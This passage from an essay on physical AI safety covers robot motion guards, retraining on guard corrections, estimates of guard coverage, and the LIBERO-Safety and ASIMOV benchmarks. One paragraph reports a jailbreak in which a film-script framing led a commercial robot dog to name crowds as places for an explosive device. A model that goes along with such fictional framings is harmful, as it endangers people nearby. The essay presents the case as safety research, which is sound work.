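Contact with a person is another exception. An arm that holds its position while pressing someone's wrist against a table keeps pressing, so it should release the pressure or back away. A stopped robot can also block the way out of a room.

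In each case, the fallback has to end in a state where the robot can safely remain, so the robot might set the mug down, take another step or move back from the wrist. RAIL could in principle use such a fallback instead of a stop, but its checks would need a model of the liquid, the robot's balance or the person. *X-Safe* leaves people and spilled liquids to future work because its guard needs a fast test for each kind of violation. Neither paper tested any of these cases.

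### Retraining on the guard's corrections

If the policy keeps making the same unsafe move, the guard has to keep correcting it. FailBank, the method of Cui and colleagues, uses the corrections to change the policy. During data collection, the policy alone controls the simulated robot, while a barrier filter with exact object positions calculates corrections that the robot doesn't carry out.

The program then selects which records to train on. It discards corrections that come too late, and from failed episodes it keeps only those from well before the danger. It also keeps uncorrected actions from successful episodes, so that training doesn't spoil behaviour that already works. Training adjusts a small set of additional weights, and the program accepts the result only if the policy's error on held-out records and its change in behaviour both stay within fixed limits. The new policy runs without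 a guard and uses only camera images and the robot's own joint and gripper readings.

The table averages ten simulated tasks with static obstacles. The researchers collected data on only one of them.

| Version | π0.5: success / contact cost | π0: success / contact cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 66.0% / 47.8 | 47.5% / 10.6 |
| Original policy with AEGIS | 49.1% / 29.0 | 44.9% / 6.3 |
| Retrained policy, no guard | 74.5% / 30.8 | 54.4% / 8.1 |

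The gains in success over the original policies are statistically significant, but the reductions in contact cost aren't. Cui and colleagues state that their results don't establish that FailBank is safer than AEGIS.

The corrections explain only part of the gain. Of the 6,535 training records, 709 contain an actual correction. On the harder apple task, retraining on these records raised the success rate from 8.0% to 34.2%. Retraining with the corrections removed from the records still raised it to 19.3%, and retraining with the corrections pointed in random directions raised it to 20.0%. On an easier task with a lemon, random directions did better than the real ones.

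Without the guard, the robot no longer needs obstacle positions or the large vision-language model that AEGIS uses to identify obstacles, and it doesn't get stuck between two controllers. But it loses the guard's limit on its commands, and avoidance depends on training data. The researchers found no reliable improvement with moving obstacles, for example.

An average cost can also hide a change in the kind of contact. On the harder apple task, the share of trials with a very high contact cost fell from 24.7% to 18.0%, but the share with no contact cost also fell, from 36.0% to 6.7%. This may be a good trade for a robot among cardboard boxes, but next to a person, frequent light contact could be worse than failing to finish the task.

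An engineer can retrain the policy and keep the guard, but the guard can still block the task. On the harder mango task, adding AEGIS to the retrained policy reduced the success rate from 94.0% to 86.0% and roughly halved the total contact cost. On the onion task, it reduced the success rate from 84.7% to 2.7%. If the guard's margin covers the onion, no policy can pick it up, however well it has learned to avoid the bottles. The engineer would have to move the bottles or reduce the margin, which requires better measurements of where the bottles are.

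## How many unsafe situations these guards can cover

Even a guard that never hindered the policy would prevent only some of the harm a robot can do. A guard's *coverage* is the share of unsafe situations in a stated deployment that it prevents. How large that share can be is unsettled, and the essay *open questions in physical ai safety* lists guardrail coverage among the field's unsolved problems.

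### Why no single percentage exists

To calculate a guard's coverage, an engineer needs a list of unsafe situations, the frequency of each, and a definition of harm. Changing any of these can greatly change the calculated coverage.

Suppose a guard prevents 90% of collisions and nothing else. In a warehouse where 90% of unsafe situations are collisions, its coverage is 81%. In a kitchen where only half are collisions and the rest are spills, burns and mix-ups, its coverage is 45%. If 10% of the unsafe situations in that kitchen are scalds, and the engineer gives each scald ten times the weight of any other unsafe situation, coverage drops to 24%.

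The collision rate also depends on what counts as a collision. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the rate with their filter was half as high when only recorded contact counted.

A broader definition of harm lowers the share further. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the new Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), lists eight kinds of risk from robots that run on large general-purpose models, including accidental physical harm, misuse, emotional dependency and loss of privacy. A robot can violate privacy without touching anything, for example by photographing a confidential letter.

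The frequencies also depend on the policy. Cui and colleagues, who built the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, found that π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes without fine-tuning for the tasks. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles reduced this to 60.3%. After fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations around obstacles, the rate was 10.0% or lower in the tests where they report it, though those tests may have used different scenes. When a policy learns to avoid obstacles, its guard has fewer collisions to prevent, so the guard's coverage can fall even though the robot is safer.

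### A chain of conditions

A guard prevents harm only if several things go right in sequence. Someone must be able to express the hazard as a constraint on the robot's state or command, and must actually have written that constraint. The robot must perceive the hazard in time. A safe command must then exist, and the robot must carry it out. Coverage is the product

$$C = p_{\text{expressible}} \times p_{\text{written}} \times p_{\text{perceived}} \times p_{\text{enforced}},$$

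where each factor is a share of the situations that passed the previous step. Because of this definition, the multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent.

As a purely hypothetical case, suppose that engineers can express 80% of the unsafe situations in some deployment and have written constraints for 87.5% of those, which makes 70% of the total. The robot perceives 90% of these in time, and the guard enforces the constraint in 95% of those. Coverage is then

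$$0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.60.$$

Perfect cameras and motors would raise coverage only to 70%. Writing a constraint for every hazard that can be expressed as one, with the same cameras and motors, would raise it to 68%. For example, the three-link arm hit a box with its unprotected first link because nobody had written the constraint, though it would have been easy to write.

A better policy can lower a guard's coverage. With the same numbers, the guard prevents 60 of 100 unsafe situations and the other 40 end in harm. Constraints exist for 70 of the 100. If training halves that group to 35, the total drops to 65, and the guard prevents 30 of them. Its coverage falls from 60% to 46%, even though the number of situations that end in harm also falls, from 40 to 35.

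Published tests allow a rough estimate of the last two factors combined, at least for obstacles on a table. In the tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, AEGIS removed about 65% of the collisions and VLPSA about 89%. For slowly moving obstacles, the multi-link filter of Agarwal and Raghunathan removed about 58%. The hypothetical case assumes 86% for these two factors, near the top of this range. With the first two factors still at 70% combined, the measured values would give a coverage of between 41% and 62%. The 70% is a guess, and no existing benchmark can measure it.

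### Action, decision and human-centred safety

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three parts, which help to sort hazards by how easily a guard can deal with them.

*Action safety* means keeping the robot's physical motion within well-defined constraints, such as collision avoidance, joint limits and safe forces. *Decision safety* concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove violates no joint limit and hits nothing, but it may start a fire. *Human-centred safety* concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over long-term interaction.

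The guards in the preceding sections fall under action safety. Kim and colleagues say that such mechanisms can't reason about semantic hazards, mistakes in the task or harmful intent. The formula alone can't, but a decision-safety hazard can sometimes become a geometric constraint once another system supplies the missing fact. The division between action safety and decision safety therefore reflects the information a guard needs more than what it can enforce. For example, if a perception system reports that the held object is a soft toy and the stove is hot, a barrier can keep the toy away from the stove.

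Human-centred safety is harder to convert into fixed thresholds. A guard can limit a robot's speed near people and keep its hand away from their faces. But Kim and colleagues point out that the sense of safety varies from person to person and changes as people get used to the robot, so a fixed threshold doesn't capture it. A guard can even make people feel less safe, because an arm that suddenly swerves to avoid a margin they can't see may startle them.

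### Five hazards

The table sorts five hazards by these definitions.

| Hazard | Kind of safety | Can a motion guard act? | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand hits a table | action | yes | position of the table, dimensions of the arm |
| The gripper crushes an object | action | yes, if it can limit force | grip force, and how much the object can bear |
| The robot pours water on electronics | decision | partly | what the container holds, where the electronics are |
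| The robot hands a knife to a child | decision | partly | that the object is a knife and the person a child |
| The robot obeys a malicious instruction | decision | rarely | the purpose of the task |

The table is the easiest case because the guard needs almost no information from the cameras.

Grip force is also a physical quantity, but a guard that only tracks distances can't limit it. A two-fingered gripper with friction coefficient $\mu$ has to press with at least $mg/2\mu$ to hold a mass $m$. For a 300-gram cup of coffee and a coefficient of 0.5, this is about 3 newtons. If the cup is made of paper and buckles at 2 newtons, the gripper can't safely hold it from the sides, and the guard has to block the grasp. It can do this only if its inputs indicate that the cup is paper and full.

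Barez (2026) observes in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot makes the same movement whether boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A guard that receives only joint angles can't tell these cases apart. If it also receives the kettle's contents and temperature and the positions of the nearest hands, it can stop the robot from tilting the kettle while a hand is below the spout. The experiments of Brunke and colleagues use context in the same way to keep a cup of water out of the space above a laptop.

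For the knife, an engineer can make up for some of the missing context with a more cautious rule, such as keeping the blade at least half a metre from every person. The robot then doesn't have to estimate anyone's age, but it also can't hand a knife to a cook. The rule still allows the robot to put the knife down on a table in front of a child, because the blade is far enough away until the child reaches for it.

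Malicious instructions are the hardest of the five situations for a guard to cover. Barez and his colleagues used ordinary text prompts to manipulate robots that run on language models. The robots refused a direct command to hit a person, but when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script, a commercial robot dog identified crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device. A guard with a protected zone around each person could block a blow, but it would not stop the dog from walking to the crowd, because every step of the walk can satisfy every constraint.

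Some harms depend on facts that a camera can't detect, such as consent or purpose. *open questions in physical ai safety* gives the example of chest compressions, which may rightly break a rib during resuscitation, though the same force would be an assault in other circumstances. The essay treats a knife near a toddler as a similar case, but that example is weaker because a camera can usually distinguish a toddler from an adult. A robot would need a separate source of information about who has authorized what to judge consent or purpose.

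### The LIBERO-Safety benchmark

The LIBERO-Safety benchmark of June 2026 comes closer than most to a list of unsafe situations, because it includes physical and semantic hazards. Its software generates 7,603 simulated scenes from 953 objects and 462 combinations of a human hand and an object. The 75 tasks fall into five groups of 15:

- grasping objects by a safe part;
- working next to a simulated person;
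- avoiding clutter on a table;
- avoiding a hand that holds an object in the air;
- recognizing unsafe instructions.

Each group has three levels of difficulty. The hardest level includes objects, hand poses or wordings that the fine-tuning data do not contain.

For the four physical groups, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight vision-language-action models on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. They ran ten trials per task for each of three training runs. The simulator ends an episode as a failure if the robot touches a protected object or presses too hard with its gripper, so a success means the robot completed the task without a violation. The table gives the success rates of four of the eight models, averaged over the three levels.

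| Model | Safe grasping | Working next to a person | Table clutter | Hand and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.8% | 85.6% | 59.1% | 55.1% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45.1% | 77.8% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 25.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| OpenVLA | 6.0% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 6.9% |

π0.5 was the best model overall, with an average of about 64%. In safe grasping, its success rate fell from 78.7% at the easiest level to 35.3% at the hardest, where the objects lay in unfamiliar orientations.

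Most of the failures that Cui and colleagues break down were not collisions. On the easiest table-clutter tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of episodes and collided in 2.7%. On the hardest tasks with a hand and an object, it succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10.0%. In many of the other failures, the arm hesitated, moved back and forth until time ran out, or grasped the wrong object without hitting anything. A perfect collision guard could therefore have prevented harm in at most 2.7% of episodes in the first set and 10.0% in the second. It would not have fixed the other failures, and the previous section showed how it might add to them.

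Unfamiliar surroundings raised the collision rate of π0.5 by only a few percentage points in the table-clutter tasks. Unseen objects raised it from 2.7% to 3.3%, and a changed layout raised it to 6.3%. This policy was trained on very varied, collision-free demonstrations, so the results don't carry over to one with ordinary training data.

In the group with unsafe instructions, a model receives an image and an instruction and has to decide whether the action is safe, but no robot moves. Cui and colleagues tested two models built to reason about robots' surroundings.

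| Model | Openly harmful instructions refused | Physically hazardous instructions refused | Hidden hazards refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only five tasks with ten attempts each, so it is weak evidence about other instructions. A model that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100%, so Cui and colleagues built a second set that includes harmless instructions.

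The four physical groups contain 60 of the 75 tasks (80%), and the simulator detects their violations through contact or force. But distance constraints fully describe the main hazard in only the two avoidance groups, which make up 40% of the tasks. Safe grasping also depends on force and on which part of an object is safe to touch, and working next to a person depends partly on understanding instructions. Some of the physically hazardous instructions could become constraints, though, if another model identified the hazard.

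The benchmark's designers gave every group the same number of tasks, so the 40% and 80% shares reflect how they organized the benchmark and don't estimate how often each hazard occurs in a real kitchen. The main tests also measured policies without guards. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully capture contact, hardware delays or people's unpredictable behaviour.

### Injury reports and standards as hazard lists

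The ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind start from injuries and everyday scenes. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They define semantic safety as the many common-sense constraints of open environments, which they consider hard to list in full. In their examples, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, tip a wine glass while moving it or point a knife at a person.

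Given the right labels, a motion guard could help with three of these. It would need a forbidden region for the toy, a tilt limit for the glass, and a limit on the knife's direction relative to people. The peanuts are different because the danger in serving them doesn't come from the motion. A guard could only stop the robot from bringing a particular bowl to a particular person, and another system would first have to decide that doing so is unsafe.

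The first ASIMOV benchmark has 2,273 evaluation instructions, set in 310 scenes or contexts. Sermanet and colleagues gave language models written rules of behaviour, called a constitution, and measured how often the models agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. The highest agreement rate was 84.3%, but this does not measure the share of harm prevented.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical constraint, such as the maximum weight the robot can lift. The scenarios and videos draw on emergency department reports from about 100 US hospitals.

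ASIMOV-2.0 doesn't preserve the injury frequencies in the hospital reports it draws on, because Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the reports across types of injury so that rare ones would appear often enough to test. Even the original frequencies wouldn't show how often robots would encounter these situations, because they describe accidents among people living without robots. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to alert the grandmother. A motion guard can only change or refuse a movement, not warn anyone, so harms that a robot ought to notice and prevent are outside its coverage by design.

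The videos better show whether a system perceives a hazard in time. Models had to name the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the correct moment in 56% of videos, and its average error was about 0.75 seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 centimetres in that time. If a guard had to wait for such a model to recognize the danger, it would often act too late, even with a correct formula. In the images with constraints, the models violated the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These were the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

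*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that Google DeepMind released a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* considers ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because testing a model's behaviour doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

Industrial standards offer another possible list. Jindal and colleagues describe ISO 10218-1:2025, the current edition of a basic standard for industrial robots, as covering broad physical hazards. This standard and earlier guidance on limiting the force of robots that work beside people inspired their own list of constraints. Motion guards are much better suited to these hazards than to those in the hospital reports, so a guard would probably score higher against this list. But a list of hazard types does not show how often each hazard occurs in a particular home or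 factory. Jindal and colleagues also note that these standards were written for traditional automation, where engineers know the task in advance.

### What a run of safe trials can show

Suppose a guard goes through 120 independent trials without a violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of such a run is $(1-p)^{120}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025,$$

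so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. A robot that performs 200 tasks a day at that rate would violate a constraint five times a day. For small rates, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a violation. To show that the same robot has fewer than one violation a year, engineers would need about 220,000 trials without one.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but RMPflow's 120 trials without a collision shared six scenes. If all the targets in a scene succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only six trials, and the upper limit would rise from 2.5% to 39%. The appropriate limit is probably somewhere between the two.

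The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 5% of the situations in a deployment are of a kind the test left out, and the guard fails in all of them. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 7%, even though the guard never failed in the test, and repeating the same test scenes wouldn't reveal the problem.

Most published tests also begin with a hazard that the guard has a constraint for, so they measure perception and enforcement, the last two factors in the chain. To measure the first two, researchers would have to collect unsafe situations without looking at the guard's constraints and then count how many the constraints describe. *open questions in physical ai safety* points out that these situations are hard to collect because nobody can ethically stage the most dangerous events with real people.

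None of the guard studies discussed so far reports field data on prevented harm. Companies may have such records, but a count of interventions would not show how much harm a guard prevented, because some corrections may be unnecessary. In the onion task, for example, AEGIS kept correcting a policy that almost never touched a bottle on its own. Similarly, a robot hand that a guard stops 5 centimetres from a glass might have stopped by itself. The F-16 rescue in the first section is an unusually clear case because the pilot was unconscious. For most cases, a useful record would need some estimate of what would have happened without each correction, for instance from replaying the situation in a simulator.

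### Explicit limits and context

Researchers who want an analytic layer value its explicit scope. An engineer can read the list of constraints, check the assumptions behind each one and see that a rule about peanuts, for example, is missing. Training a model to behave safely doesn't produce such a list. Kim and colleagues add that even a well-trained model has no hard limit on its own mistakes, so nothing stops an unsafe action when the training fails. Barez likewise calls for layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake.

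A robot can, however, obey every physical constraint and still cause serious harm. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick them into unsafe actions. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Robey explains that shutting down at predefined limits used to be enough because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. His team proposes explicit written rules for the models, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that include information about safety.

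*open questions in physical ai safety* goes further, claiming that current work protects the wrong layer because preventing a robot from bumping into people is a solved problem. This contradicts the results for camera-guided arms, which still collided in almost 9% of episodes even with VLPSA. Collision avoidance is close to solved where the guard has exact geometry and enough time to stop, but guards on home robots often have neither. The essay's concern about robots' decisions is reasonable, but it doesn't justify neglecting collisions.

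The two positions are compatible, and Barez, who co-wrote *Beyond alignment*, holds both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a combined approach in which a model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems handle hazards such as collisions. Kim and colleagues propose a similar structure, with one gate that rejects unsafe plans and another that filters motion commands.

In the hypothetical case, the guard prevented 60% of unsafe situations, and 30% had no constraint. If a second gate that checks plans caught 55% of that 30%, about the average refusal rate of RynnBrain-CoP, total coverage would rise to about 76%. This assumes that RynnBrain-CoP would do as well on real plans as on the benchmark's instructions, and it ignores the harmless requests that the gate would refuse.

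Adding gates does not help if they all miss the same problem. In Or's example, a warehouse robot has an outdated map. The instruction to move to a pallet is harmless, so the check on instructions passes it. The planner proposes a shortcut, and the low-level controller accepts the command because the aisle is clear on the map. Each component works as designed, but the robot still drives into an aisle that may be blocked. For this reason, Or wants a separate check on whether the robot's information is reliable enough for the proposed action.
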